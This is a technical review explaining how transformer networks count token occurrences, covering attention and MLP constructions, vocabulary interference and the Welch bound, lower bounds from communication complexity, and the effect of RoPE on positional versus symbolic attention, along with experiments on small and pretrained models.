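If the line is lowered by almost one half, rounding can correct an original overshoot of almost 1, so a segment near count $k$ can span about $2\sqrt{k}$ counts. Ten segments that meet at 3, 7, 13, 21, 31, 43, 57, 73 and 91 give the right answer for every count up to 100, and about ten hidden units can produce them. The width therefore has to grow, but the argument supports growth with $\sqrt{n}$, not with $n$. The weights still become large. The last segment has a slope of about −10,000, which magnifies any error in the attention weight by the same factor.

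All of this applies to a network that outputs a number, whereas a classifier with one label per count does not have to invert the attention weight. If $u$ is that weight and label $j$ gets the score $2u/j - 1/j^2$, the highest score goes to the label whose $1/j$ is closest to $u$, so a single hidden unit that passes on $u$ is enough. As Shaffy and colleagues put it, a regression read-out has to recover the distances between counts, while a classifier only needs their order. They prove that, in one softmax attention layer without an MLP or layer normalization, the longest trained vector has to grow in proportion to the maximum input length if the output is a number, but a classifier can keep all its vectors within a fixed bound.

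The classifier has other drawbacks. It stores one output vector per count, and the winning label's lead shrinks as the maximum length grows. In classifiers that Shaffy and colleagues trained with layer normalization after attention, the smallest lead fell from about $10^{-3}$ at a maximum length of 100 to $10^{-6}$ at 1,000.

### Inventory-based and relation-based counting

Behrens and colleagues draw a similar distinction under different names. In inventory-based counting, the MLP has a unit for every symbol in the vocabulary and uses these units to find the queried symbol. In relation-based counting, attention compares tokens in pairs, and the MLP only has to read one quantity.

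The Histogram solution is inventory-based counting with equal attention weights. Inventory-based counting also includes networks whose attention favours matches but whose MLP still looks up each symbol separately. CountAttend is a form of relation-based counting, but it differs from the form Behrens and colleagues construct. Their networks have no positional encoding and must produce an answer at every position, so a marker on the last token would not help. They read the count from the weight of a start token or, without softmax, from an ordinary sum. The network without softmax that Ouellette and colleagues trained on coloured grids also uses relation-based counting.

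### Which attention needs which MLP

Behrens and colleagues tested how the choice of attention mechanism determines the counting method. Their networks solve the histogram task for sequences of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32 symbols. Each network has one attention layer with one head, an MLP with one hidden layer, and a classifier with one label per count, but no layer normalization.

They compared attention whose weights depend on the tokens with a simpler kind, which they call linear mixing, where the weights form one learned table that is the same for every input. They tried both with and without softmax, and they also tried token-dependent attention with a start token. For embedding dimensions of at least 32, where every symbol can have its own direction, they wrote down weights that solve the task perfectly:

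| Attention weights | Softmax | Start token | Hidden units in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every input | with or without | no | 32 |
| Depend on the tokens | no | no | 1 |
| Depend on the tokens | no | yes | 1 |
| Depend on the tokens | yes | yes | 1 |
| Depend on the tokens | yes | no | 32 |

Attention with a fixed table of weights cannot compare tokens, so the MLP has to compare them. This construction is the Histogram solution described above.

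Without softmax, one hidden unit is enough because attention can form a true sum. Behrens and colleagues add the same extra component to every embedding, so a matching token gets a weight of 35 and any other token gets 34. If four of the ten tokens match, the weights add up to $4 \times 35 + 6 \times 34 = 344$. With no matches, the total would be 340, so the hidden unit subtracts 340 to get the count of 4.

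Softmax makes that trick useless, because a component that all tokens share comes out of the average unchanged, whatever the count. A start token solves the problem because it can have a component that no symbol has. In the construction, it gets the same score as a match. At length 10 its weight is

$$\frac{e}{(c+1)\,e + (10-c)},$$

which is 0.188 for a count of one, 0.168 for two, 0.096 for nine and 0.091 for ten. A single hidden unit passes this value to the classifier. Attention does not have to be sharp here, because the length is fixed and the non-matching tokens contribute a predictable amount.

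Without a start token, softmax attention still gives more weight to matches, but the network has to read the result separately for each symbol. Behrens and colleagues explain why a shared counting direction fails in this case. Their constructions show only how many units suffice, and they do not prove that at least 32 are needed.

### What the trained networks did

For each kind of attention, Behrens and colleagues trained five networks at every combination of 14 embedding dimensions and 14 MLP widths, both ranging from 1 to 128. Each network trained for 500 rounds, with 10,000 new sequences per round, and was tested on 3,000 others. They filled the sequences in blocks of random size so that large counts were common. If they had drawn every token independently, about three quarters of the tokens would have occurred only once, and a network could have reached about that accuracy by always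 answering 1.

The trained networks followed the pattern in the table. With a start token, networks with a single hidden unit came close to 100% accuracy once the embedding dimension exceeded 32, with or without softmax. Networks using token-dependent attention with neither softmax nor a start token did about as well. With softmax but no start token, accuracy approached 100% only when both the embedding dimension and the MLP width were above about 32. Adding a second layer slightly extended the range of successful sizes but did not change the pattern.

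This is good evidence that the constructions capture a real constraint on training, but it does not show that trained networks use the same weights. To check, Behrens and colleagues examined several trained networks. One with softmax, a start token and only two hidden units reached 99.9% accuracy. The weight on its start token varied with the count, as in the construction. They then fed the MLP artificial mixtures of embeddings to test whether it relied on this weight. Changing the start token's share changed the predicted count, but replacing the other symbols did not.

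Unlike the CountAttend construction, the same network gave less weight to tokens that matched the query than to tokens that did not. This works equally well, because each additional match leaves more weight for the start token, whereas in CountAttend it leaves less.

Two networks without a start token learned inventories. One used a fixed table of attention weights with softmax and reached 100% accuracy with 64 dimensions and 64 hidden units. Its weights were nearly equal, at about 0.16 for a token's own position and 0.09 for each of the others. The other used token-dependent attention with softmax and reached 99.5% with 32 dimensions and 32 hidden units. Its attention favoured matching tokens. But when Behrens and colleagues fed artificial mixtures to the two MLPs, the predicted count depended mainly on the share of the symbol in the residual stream, so both MLPs were looking that symbol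 up.

Embeddings do not have to be orthogonal, because a count is a whole number and small errors do not change the answer. The amount of overlap the constructions tolerate depends on the attention. At length 10, a fixed attention table requires all overlaps to be below 1/17, while token-dependent attention without softmax, combined with 32 hidden units, tolerates overlaps up to 1/3. In the token-dependent case, a non-matching token's overlap affects both its attention weight and the MLP's output, so the error is the square of the overlap, and an overlap of 0.3 causes an error of only 0.09. Behrens and colleagues found 32 embeddings in 12 dimensions with small enough overlaps. Softmax can reduce the errors further by sharpening attention.

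### Solutions that training misses

With softmax, a start token and one hidden unit, four dimensions are enough for any number of symbols in exact arithmetic. Behrens and colleagues programmed a working solution of this kind for 32 symbols and length 10, but none of their training runs solved the task with so few dimensions. The embeddings in this solution are so close together that attention has to be extremely sharp to separate them, and the researchers suspect that this need for precision makes the solution hard to learn.

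Behrens and colleagues repeated the experiment at lengths 5, 15 and 30 with the same 32 symbols. At length 5, some kinds of attention needed fewer dimensions, as expected when there are fewer counts to tell apart. Accuracy at length 15 was only slightly worse than at length 10. At length 30 it was much lower, far below what the constructions achieve, even in models with at least 32 dimensions and 32 hidden units. At that size, every kind of attention in the table still has a perfect solution. Rounding cannot be the reason, because neighbouring shares still differ by 1/30. Behrens and colleagues think the larger number of possible inputs makes training harder. They kept the amount of training the same at all lengths, so longer training might close part of the gap.

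Shaffy and colleagues measured a similar shortfall in networks that output a number and have layer normalization with a learned scale after attention. They capped the size of every trained vector and looked for the greatest length at which the network's output still rounded to the correct count on all inputs. With a cap of 3,000, their construction counts correctly up to length 86,535, but the trained networks reached only 10,000. In networks without normalization, the parameters soon became large enough for a correct solution. But the weight of the extra token relative to the others, which has to be very large in their construction, grew much more slowly. Most of these networks came close to rounding correctly but didn't achieve it.

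Training may also reach a partial solution before it finds a full one. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) follows a two-layer transformer that reads 16 tokens drawn from 12 symbols and then outputs their counts one after another. Early in training, its output was almost entirely one number repeated. This is a reasonable first guess, since always answering 2 would be right for about 37% of the tokens, but it doesn't require counting the symbols.

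When a transformer can learn either method, its starting point can determine which one it learns. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, trained a one-layer transformer with positional encodings on the histogram task, using 15 symbols and sequences of length 15. In one version, they zeroed and froze the weights that gave attention access to the tokens, so it could use only positions. In the other, they removed its access to positions instead. With only positions, attention pooled the tokens almost uniformly and the MLP did the counting, while with only tokens, identical tokens attended more to each other. Both networks scored close to 100%. Neither changed much when they unfroze the weights and continued training, so each had reached a stable solution.

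Because the authors steered the networks towards these solutions, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training reaches either one. A network may also combine them. Among Behrens and colleagues' networks with at least 32 dimensions and 32 hidden units, those that could use only the inventory method had MLPs that responded strongly to 32 separate directions, one for each symbol. Where relation-based counting was also possible, a single direction often dominated, as that method would require, but a weaker trace of the 32 directions remained.

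## Why a large vocabulary makes counting harder

The Histogram solution needs token vectors that barely overlap, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ orthogonal vectors. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that language models have to fit more than fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. Some of the vectors then have to overlap, so every occurrence of one token slightly changes the totals of others, an effect called interference.

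### Three tokens in two dimensions

Without its d, the example sequence is "a a b b a c c a". Suppose its three letters have vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart: a is (1, 0), b is (−0.5, 0.87) and c is (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two different letters is −0.5. For simplicity, attention here adds the vectors instead of averaging them. Four a's, two b's and two c's add up to (2, 0). The dot product of this sum with the vector for a should be 4, the number of a's, but it is 2 because each b and each c subtracts one half. For b, the result is −1 instead of 2.

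A model can still correct this if it has access to the length. Each occurrence of another letter subtracts 1/2, so the result for a letter that occurs $c$ times among $n$ is $c - (n-c)/2$. Solving for $c$ with $n = 8$ gives 4 for a and 2 for b. The same correction works for any $m$ tokens in $m-1$ dimensions, so being one dimension short doesn't prevent exact counting when the length is available.

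With a fourth letter, the plane can become too small. Suppose a and c point in opposite directions, and b and d do too, at right angles to the first pair. The full sequence "a a b b a c c d a" then adds up to (2, 1). But a sequence of the same length with three a's, three b's, one c and two d's also adds up to (2, 1), so no read-out can distinguish the two.

### How large the error becomes

Let $J$ be the largest dot product, ignoring its sign, between the vectors of two different tokens, all of length 1. The Welch bound sets a minimum for it:

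$$J \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}}.$$

For three tokens in two dimensions, the minimum is 0.5, so no arrangement has smaller overlaps than the one above. When $m$ is much larger than $d$, the minimum approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Yehudai and colleagues use this bound to show that the Histogram solution fails when $m \ge 2d$. In that case, two tokens have an overlap of at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$. Fill half of the sequence with one of them and half with the other, and ask for the count of the second. The $n/2$ copies of the wrong token then shift the result by at least

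$$\frac{n}{2\sqrt{2d-1}}.$$

The theorem states that the error is at least $0.25\sqrt{n}$, a bound the proof obtains by setting $n = d$. This understates the error for long sequences, because at a fixed $d$ the error grows in proportion to $n$, not its square root. With 64 dimensions, the error is at least 2.8 for 64 tokens and 8.9 for 200. For sequences much shorter than $d$, the error can be far below $0.25\sqrt{n}$.

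The theorem describes the worst input. If the tokens are drawn uniformly at random, many small overlaps with different signs partly cancel. With vectors spread as evenly as possible, the interference then has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n(1/d - 1/m)}$. The true count also varies between sequences, by about $\sqrt{n/m}$. For $d = 64$ and $n = 200$ this gives:

| Vocabulary size | Smallest possible $J$ | Typical interference | Typical variation of the true count |
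|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 80 | 0.056 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 128 | 0.089 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 256 | 0.108 | 1.53 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 0.117 | 1.65 | 0.63 |

At $m = 2d$, the interference is as large as the variation being measured. More generally, the best linear read-out recovers about $d/m$ of the variance in the counts, averaged over tokens. This share falls smoothly as the vocabulary grows, so there is no geometric reason to expect a sudden collapse at $m = d$.

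For a language model with 4,096 dimensions and 150,000 tokens, the Welch bound is 0.015. If some pair has exactly this overlap, 33 copies of one token are enough to shift the other's total by more than one half. Random vectors have a larger maximum overlap, which Yehudai and colleagues note is of order $\sqrt{\log m/d}$. Here that is about 0.1, so five copies would be enough. But most pairs of random vectors overlap far less, by about 1/64. How much interference a text produces also depends on how repetitive it is. A thousand other tokens, all different, would typically cause an error of about 0.5, while a thousand copies of a single other token would typically cause an error of about 16.

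Training may reduce the damage from common tokens. Liu and colleagues studied a toy network that had to store many features of varying frequency in a few dimensions. Frequent features tended to get longer vectors, and the long vectors overlapped less with each other. The four families of open language models they examined also had many more token vectors than dimensions.

### What a better read-out can recover

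These errors come from reading the count with a dot product. The width a network needs depends on the decoder, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A linear decoder that has to work for every combination of $k$ nonzero features needs a width nearly quadratic in $k$, which in counting is the number of different tokens in the sequence. Sparse optimization, which searches for a small set of features that explains the vector, can work with a width proportional to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. But it usually takes many steps, and it is unclear whether a single MLP could do the same.

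In exact arithmetic, a single dimension can store all the counts. Let a be 1, b be 10, c be 100 and d be 1,000. The nine-letter example then adds up to 1,224, whose digits from right to left give four a's, two b's, two c's and one d. This works for sequences of up to nine letters, and a larger base extends it to longer ones. But the number of digits grows with the vocabulary, and extracting one digit from the middle of a number is a highly nonlinear operation. So a small dimension can still preserve the counts, but it can require more numerical precision and make the counts harder for the MLP to extract.

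Attention can also reduce interference before the vectors are added. For sequences of 10 tokens from 32 symbols, Behrens and colleagues calculate how many dimensions their constructions need if the embeddings reach the Welch bound. A fixed table of attention weights needs 29, only three fewer than orthogonal vectors. By their formula, token-dependent attention without softmax needs only 8 if the MLP has 32 hidden units. With softmax, 8 dimensions are also enough, and the Welch bound no longer matters because the embeddings can encode each symbol's number in binary and sharp attention can distinguish similar vectors.

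Several of their trained networks reached almost perfect accuracy with fewer than 32 dimensions, which confirms that $d = m$ is not a strict limit. The smallest of these had close to the number of dimensions that the softmax construction requires. Networks with token-dependent attention and no softmax tended to overcount when they had too few dimensions. This fits the construction described earlier, where each error is the square of an overlap. Squares are never negative, so the errors can only raise the count.

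The savings shrink in longer sequences. In the formula for fixed attention, the required dimension then approaches the full vocabulary size.

### A bound for networks of any depth

Yehudai and colleagues get a result that doesn't depend on one particular method by considering how sensitive a network has to be to small changes in its input. A network has a Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving its input vectors by a total distance $\delta$ never changes its numerical output by more than $K\delta$. If two tokens have nearly the same vector but the network has to count them separately, $K$ must be large.

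The proof for the most frequent element starts with the two closest token vectors, $u$ and $v$, at a distance $\epsilon$. One sequence consists of $n$ copies of $u$, so the right answer is $n$. In the other, half of the copies are replaced by $v$, so the right answer is $n/2$. The distance between the two inputs is $\epsilon\sqrt{n/2}$ and the answers differ by $n/2$, which gives

$$K \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{n/2}}{\epsilon}.$$

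If both sequences end in $u$, their query counts are also $n$ and $n/2$, so the argument applies to query count too. It holds for any number of layers.

The vocabulary enters through $\epsilon$. If all $m$ vectors have length at most $R$, one can draw a ball of radius $\epsilon/2$ around each of them. These balls don't overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius $R + \epsilon/2$. Comparing volumes gives

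$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{2R}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

From this, Yehudai and colleagues conclude that $K$ must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}\,m^{1/d}/R$.

At realistic sizes, the vocabulary hardly affects this bound. For $d = 64$ and $m = 512$, the factor $m^{1/d}$ is about 1.10. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $m = 150{,}000$, it is about 1.003. Doubling the vocabulary in the second case would raise the factor by less than 0.02%.

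The volume argument is even weaker than these factors suggest. In the smaller example, it guarantees that the closest two vectors are at most $19.5R$ apart, but any two vectors of length at most $R$ are already within $2R$ of each other. The argument therefore adds nothing until $m$ exceeds $2^d$, which for 64 dimensions is more than $10^{19}$ tokens.

The bound still grows with input length. With a distance of $2R$, it is $\sqrt{n/2}/(2R)$, or about 35 for 10,000 tokens and vectors of length 1. A deep network can easily reach this sensitivity because the sensitivities of successive layers can multiply. With 24 layers, an average factor of 1.16 per layer would be enough.

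Shaffy and colleagues show more directly that length causes trouble even with a small vocabulary. They prove that vector size grows with the maximum length $L$ in networks that output a number, even when there are only two symbols and an end marker. At a fixed dimension, the size grows as $L$ without layer normalization after attention, as $L^{3/2}$ with plain layer normalization there, and as $L^{3/4}$ if the normalization also has a learned scale and offset. So when a model counts badly in long texts, its vocabulary is not necessarily the cause.

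### The most frequent element in one layer

Yehudai and colleagues prove a limit on one-layer transformers for the most-frequent-element task, which holds for any embeddings and an MLP of any size. The proof uses a problem from communication theory called set disjointness. Alice and Bob each have a list of $N$ bits and want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same position. Any fixed procedure that always gives the right answer requires them to exchange at least $N$ bits in the worst case.

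They could use a transformer to answer the question. At position $j$, Alice writes the token $s_j$ if her bit is 1 and $y_j$ if it is 0. Bob writes the same $s_j$ for a 1 but a different token, $z_j$, for a 0. If Alice has 101 and Bob has 011, the combined sequence is

$$s_1\; y_2\; s_3\; z_1\; s_2\; s_3,$$

where $s_3$ occurs twice because both have a 1 in the third position. If Bob's last bit were 0, every token would occur once. The count of the most frequent element is therefore 2 if they share a 1 and 1 if they don't.

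Alice and Bob can run the transformer together without showing each other their tokens. They add a final query token that both know, and for each attention head they do the following:

1. Alice adds up the exponentials of the scores for her tokens and sends Bob the sum.
2. Bob adds his own exponentials and sends back the complete softmax denominator.
3. Alice computes her tokens' contribution to the weighted average, a vector with $d$ entries, and sends it to Bob.
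4. Bob adds his tokens' contribution and has the head's output.

Bob then runs the MLP by himself, so its size makes no difference. If the layer has $h$ heads of dimension $d$ and stores each number with $p$ bits, the two players exchange $hp(d+2)$ bits. This total must be at least $N$, because set disjointness can't be solved with less communication. The construction needs about $3N$ different tokens and $2N$ positions, so in general $dhp$ must be at least of order $\min(m, n)$.

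The number of bits that the attention layer can pass on has to grow, and this number depends as much on precision as on dimension. A layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers can pass on about 66,600 bits. The argument rules out such a layer only for sequences of more than 133,000 tokens and vocabularies of about 200,000. It rules out a single head with 64 dimensions and 32-bit numbers only for sequences of more than about 4,200 tokens.

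Yehudai and colleagues also show that $d = m$ is enough. One attention head with equal weights produces the histogram, $\log n$ bits of precision can represent the counts, and an MLP with on the order of $m^2$ hidden units finds the largest count. Dimension therefore has to grow in proportion to the vocabulary if precision stays fixed and sequences are long enough. But the construction is hardly practical for a language model, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would require billions of hidden units.

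The lower bound applies to one layer. Combining known constructions appears to avoid it with two layers, although Yehudai and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that additional layers would not remove the limit. In the first layer, each position could determine its own token's count from the attention weight on a start token. Behrens and colleagues do this with a dimension that grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In the second layer, the last position could attend to the position with the highest count. This would require very sharp attention, but no position would have to store the complete histogram.

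### Networks trained from scratch

In the 2024 version of their paper, Yehudai and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with four heads on both tasks. The models had between 8 and 128 dimensions, and the vocabularies had 5 to 150 tokens. Each sequence was ten times as long as the vocabulary, so every token occurred ten times on average. For each dimension $d$, they recorded the vocabulary size at which accuracy fell below 80%. This vocabulary size grew roughly in proportion to $d$ for both tasks.

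That supports a link between dimension and vocabulary, but it isn't evidence of a sudden transition, because a gradual decline would also cross 80% at some point. The design also doesn't separate vocabulary from input length, since a network with a vocabulary of 150 received 1,500 tokens and one with a vocabulary of 5 received only 50.

The 2026 version varies the two separately. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 dimensions on query count, using sequences of 50, 100 and 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. The networks had a causal mask and absolute position embeddings learned during training. Each trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences. The test sequences came from the same distribution as the training ones.

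Yehudai and colleagues measured performance as the absolute error divided by the expected count, $n/m + 1$, where the 1 is there because the query token always occurs at least once. They compared the networks with random guessing. The networks were almost perfect with small vocabularies. As expected from the calculations above, their errors increased steadily as the vocabulary grew, without a sharp threshold at $m = d$.

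Changing the vocabulary size at a fixed sequence length also changes the task. With 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 16, the query token occurs about four times, and the best constant answer has a normalized error of 0.32. That error rises to 0.39 with a vocabulary of 64, then falls to 0.09 with 512, where the query token usually occurs just once and always answering 1 is right 91% of the time. A normalized error that beats the best constant answer for one vocabulary size can therefore be worse than a constant answer for another.

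Larger vocabularies also leave less training for each token. Every network was trained on about 1.5 million sequences, so each token was the query about 96,000 times in a 16-token vocabulary but only about 3,000 times in a 512-token one. Some of the decline could therefore come from too little training rather than too few dimensions. Training the networks with larger vocabularies for longer would help distinguish the two.

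The newer networks did much worse at finding the most frequent element. Yehudai and colleagues gave them three layers and three heads to make the task easier to learn, and tested them with 16, 32 and 64 dimensions on sequences of length 50. Even with a vocabulary of 16, the networks barely beat random guessing. Yehudai and colleagues attribute this to the need to keep a separate count for every token and then find the largest.

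A lack of dimensions can't explain the failure at that vocabulary size, because $d = m$ is sufficient and two of the three settings have more dimensions than tokens. The communication bound doesn't apply to networks with three layers, and it would allow these sizes even with one. Training is the more likely cause. The 2024 networks exceeded 80% accuracy on the same task when the vocabulary was small enough, and they trained on about the same number of sequences, 1.6 million. But their batches contained only 16 sequences, so they received 100,000 updates instead of 3,000. The learning rate and sequence lengths also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

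### Pretrained models that answer directly

Yehudai and colleagues also tested language models that had not been trained specifically to count. In 2024, they showed Gemini 1.5 lists in which each of $m$ different numbers occurred about ten times, and asked how often one of them appeared, telling the model to respond with one number. For comparison, they used lists of the same length with only two different numbers, where the number to be counted also occurred about ten times. They repeated each test 100 times. The average error increased with $m$ and was higher than for the two-number lists.

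This comparison keeps both the length and the expected count the same, so neither can explain the difference. But it doesn't show that the model ran out of dimensions. Interference in a given list comes only from the tokens in that list, and a model of this size probably has enough dimensions to make their vectors orthogonal. The vectors may still not be orthogonal, since numbers appear in similar contexts and could have similar vectors.

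The 2026 version tested four small instruction-tuned models from 2024: Phi 3.5 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and the 3B versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each list contained 5 to 30 numbers, drawn from a set of two, four or eight distinct values. The models were told to answer with just one number, so that they could not count step by step in their answers. Each combination of list length and vocabulary size had ten random lists. The errors grew as the lists became longer.

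These tests use at most eight different tokens, and each model has more than 2,000 dimensions, so they don't test the effect of $m$ exceeding $d$ and are far from the conditions under which the theorems predict interference. They do show that small models miscount short lists when they have to answer immediately. They also lack the control from the Gemini experiment. In a list of 30, going from two to eight different numbers reduces the expected count from about 15 to about 4, so a larger vocabulary could make the task easier. With ten lists per combination, a difference of one or two correct answers could easily be chance.

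Results for newer models are hard to compare with these because the models may count in writing even when asked not to. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.6's counting limit at between 320 and 424 copies of a repeated item when replies can run to 8,192 tokens. In a related test with a tighter token limit, the same model was asked for only a whole number, but 400 of its 460 replies were written-out counting that was cut off at the token limit.

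## Attention by position when the evidence has no fixed place

Overlapping vectors make a count less precise after attention has collected the tokens, but attention can also collect the wrong tokens. A head can select tokens by content ("every token like this one") or by position ("the token three places back"). The symbols to be counted can appear anywhere, so a positional rule that works for one sequence may fail on the next.

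### Fixed offsets and moving symbols

In "a a b b a c c d a", the a's stand 0, 4, 7 and 8 places back from the end. A head that gives each of these offsets a weight of 1/4 puts all its attention on a's, and multiplying their share by four gives the right count. If the same letters are reordered as "b a c b a d a c a", those offsets hold three a's and one b. The result is 3 instead of 4, because the a two places back from the end gets no weight.

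Fixed windows can also count a token twice. If one head adds up the a's in positions 1 to 5 and another those in positions 5 to 9, an a at position 5 enters both sums. Both sequences above have an a there, so both get a total of 5 instead of 4. Subtracting 1 would correct them, and if every training sequence had an a at position 5, this correction would fit the training data perfectly but fail on any sequence with another letter there.

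More generally, suppose a head gives position $j$ the weight $w_j$ regardless of which token is there. Swapping an a at position $j$ with a b at position $k$ changes the share of attention on a's by $w_k - w_j$, although the count stays the same. So the share can track the count in every arrangement only if all the weights are equal. An MLP could in principle correct for unequal weights, but it would first have to work out which positions hold an a. The two methods described earlier avoid this problem because the Histogram solution weights all positions equally and CountAttend selects by content.

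Position still helps in two ways. It can supply the text's length, which lets a model convert a letter's share of the text into a count, and it can mark boundaries. To count the a's in the second sentence of a text, a model has to distinguish them from the identical a's in the first.

### How RoPE mixes the two

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair at its own speed. One pair contributes to the score in proportion to

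$$|q|\,|k|\cos(\theta\Delta + \varphi),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two tokens, $\theta$ is the rotation per token and $\varphi$ is the angle between query and key before rotation. The tokens determine the lengths and $\varphi$, and the positions determine $\Delta$. Since the cosine depends on the sum of the two angles, it is hard to isolate a clean positional factor, as *LLM Biases* (2026) points out.

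The literature calls $\theta$ a frequency, meaning the frequency of rotation, not how often a symbol occurs. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual schedule for a head of dimension $d$ as $\theta_f = 10000^{-2f/d}$, with $f$ running from 0 to $d/2-1$. With 128 dimensions, the fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Over 1,000 tokens the slowest pair turns by less than 7 degrees, so a match that far back scores almost the same as one nearby.

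Faster rotation can distort a count. In this example, CountAttend has a matching score of 4, which rotation changes to $4\cos(\theta\Delta)$, while all other letters still score 0. With $\theta = 0.1$, the a's in "a a b b a c c d a" get scores of 4, 3.68, 3.06 and 2.79, from the last to the first. The last a then has an attention weight of 0.40. The reciprocal is 2.5, which gives a rounded count of 3. If the four a's are the last four letters instead, the reciprocal is 3.8, which rounds to the correct 4. At the slowest rotation, both arrangements give 4.

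Wang and colleagues show that an attention head learns to use rotation speeds that suit its task. They trained a single head to decide whether a special token lay inside a window of fixed position and width. The head used only a narrow band of rotation speeds, and these were slower when the window was wider.

They also measured how widely heads in Llama 3 8B spread their attention, using the effective length $1/\sum_i \alpha_i^2$, where $\alpha_i$ is the weight on token $i$. This equals $n$ for a head that pools $n$ tokens equally and $c$ for one that divides its attention equally among $c$ matches. One head in the first layer had an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grew roughly in proportion to the input. A head near the end of the network stayed at 1 or 2 at every input length. A head this narrow can retrieve a single token but cannot collect scattered occurrences.

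### Positional and symbolic heads

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, test for this distinction by rearranging the tokens before the query and comparing the attention scores. A head acts positionally on an input if each position keeps its score whichever token is there, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. They prove that a head can do both only if its scores are all equal, and that a head that comes close to doing both must have nearly equal scores.

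Pooling with equal weights therefore meets both definitions, while CountAttend without rotation is purely symbolic. A head that acts positionally with unequal weights has the problem described above when symbols move.

To test whether rotation frequency causes the behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer, one-head transformers, each with a single frequency. The inputs had 32 tokens and a query, and the vocabulary had 16 symbols and 32 integers. The ten frequencies ranged from no rotation to one full turn over the whole input. For a third task, they also gave the head a second frequency.

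| Task | Required answer | Rotation that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Index | the symbol at a stated position | relatively fast |
| Information retrieval | the integer attached to the query symbol, which occurs once | none or slow |
| Partial induction | the integer attached to the query symbol's last occurrence | one pair without rotation and one that rotates slowly enough |

The proofs match these results. A symbolic head in a one-layer model cannot solve the index task because its output stays the same when the earlier tokens are rearranged, a property that counting requires. A positional head cannot solve the retrieval task unless an MLP does the matching. Partial induction needs both positional and symbolic information, and no model with a single frequency solved it.

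Accuracy also depended on the answer's position in the input. It was lowest in the middle when rotation was too slow for the index task, but highest there when rotation was too fast for retrieval. The retrieval pattern is more worrying for counting because it suggests that the same token gets a different weight in different positions.

Because the experiment controlled the frequency directly, it is good evidence of cause and effect in these small networks. But none of the tasks involves counting. Each needs only the largest weight to fall on the right token, whereas CountAttend needs all matching tokens to have nearly equal weights, so a rotation slow enough for retrieval may still be too fast for an accurate count.

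Urrutia and colleagues then tested five small pretrained models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 families. The prompts listed 256 people with their favourite colours and asked about one person. Swapping entries showed whether attention stayed in place (positional) or followed the names (symbolic). In general, slowly rotating pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. At the fastest rotations, some heads scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means nearly uniform attention. Averaging attention over each entry may have contributed to this result. An entry such as "Alice likes the color Red" has about six tokens, roughly one full turn of the fastest pair, so averaging could hide variation in attention within the entry.

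### Counting inside brackets

Some counting tasks need position and content together. Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, trained networks to count the 1s inside each bracketed region of a string. For

[ 0 ] [ 1 0 1 ] 0 [ 1 ] 1 [ ] 0

the answers are 0, 2, 1 and 0. The training strings had 512 tokens and four regions, whose places and lengths varied. One attention layer, the encoder, read the string. A second, the decoder, received the four region labels and returned a probability for every possible count. Both layers had a single head.

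With a causal mask in the encoder, the best networks reached almost 100% accuracy, but without one, accuracy was very low whatever the positional encoding. The mask provides information the network needs about which region each 1 belongs to, although the number of 1s in a region does not depend on their order.

In the best network, each 1 in the encoder attended only to the brackets before it. Inside region $k$, it can attend to $k$ opening brackets and $k-1$ closing ones. If they all get equal weight, the share of opening brackets is

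$$\frac{k}{2k-1},$$

which is 1, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.57 for the four regions. Between regions the share is 0.5. It serves as a region label that does not depend on how many 0s and 1s came before. Without the mask, every 1 would attend to all four opening and all four closing brackets and get 0.5 everywhere. The decoder then attends to the 1s with the right label and to a start token, which serves as the fixed reference for recovering the count.

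Golkar and colleagues prove that this construction works for any length and any number of regions, although the labels get closer together. The fourth and fifth differ by only 1/63. They also prove that a network with no mask and no positional encoding cannot solve the task if its output ignores token order. For example, "[ 1 ] [ ]" and "[ ] [ 1 ]" contain the same tokens but have different answers.

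They also claim that RoPE and ALiBi cannot distinguish earlier tokens from later ones without a mask. This is true of ALiBi but not of RoPE as usually defined. If $\varphi$ is 90 degrees, the RoPE score is proportional to $-\sin(\theta\Delta)$, which has opposite signs on the two sides of the query. Unmasked networks with RoPE may therefore fail because of training, or because it is difficult to approximate a sharp boundary with a smooth curve.

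The most accurate individual masked network had no positional encoding (NoPE), but NoPE also varied most between runs and sometimes failed to reach a good solution. RoPE was nearly as accurate and reached good solutions more often. Networks with learned absolute positions did much worse, and their attention favoured particular places in the string although no place mattered more than another. ALiBi improved as its distance penalty got smaller, which made it more like NoPE. A single head is a hard test for ALiBi because it normally combines several heads with different penalties.

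The comparison uses three training runs per configuration. Golkar and colleagues report 12 results for each configuration, one per region and run, because a network could fail on one region and get the other three right. The four results from one network are not independent, so the evidence that RoPE is more reliable than NoPE is weak. The evidence about how RoPE succeeds is more direct. In the best RoPE network, attention depended mainly on the slowest rotations, and the network used the same method as the best NoPE network.

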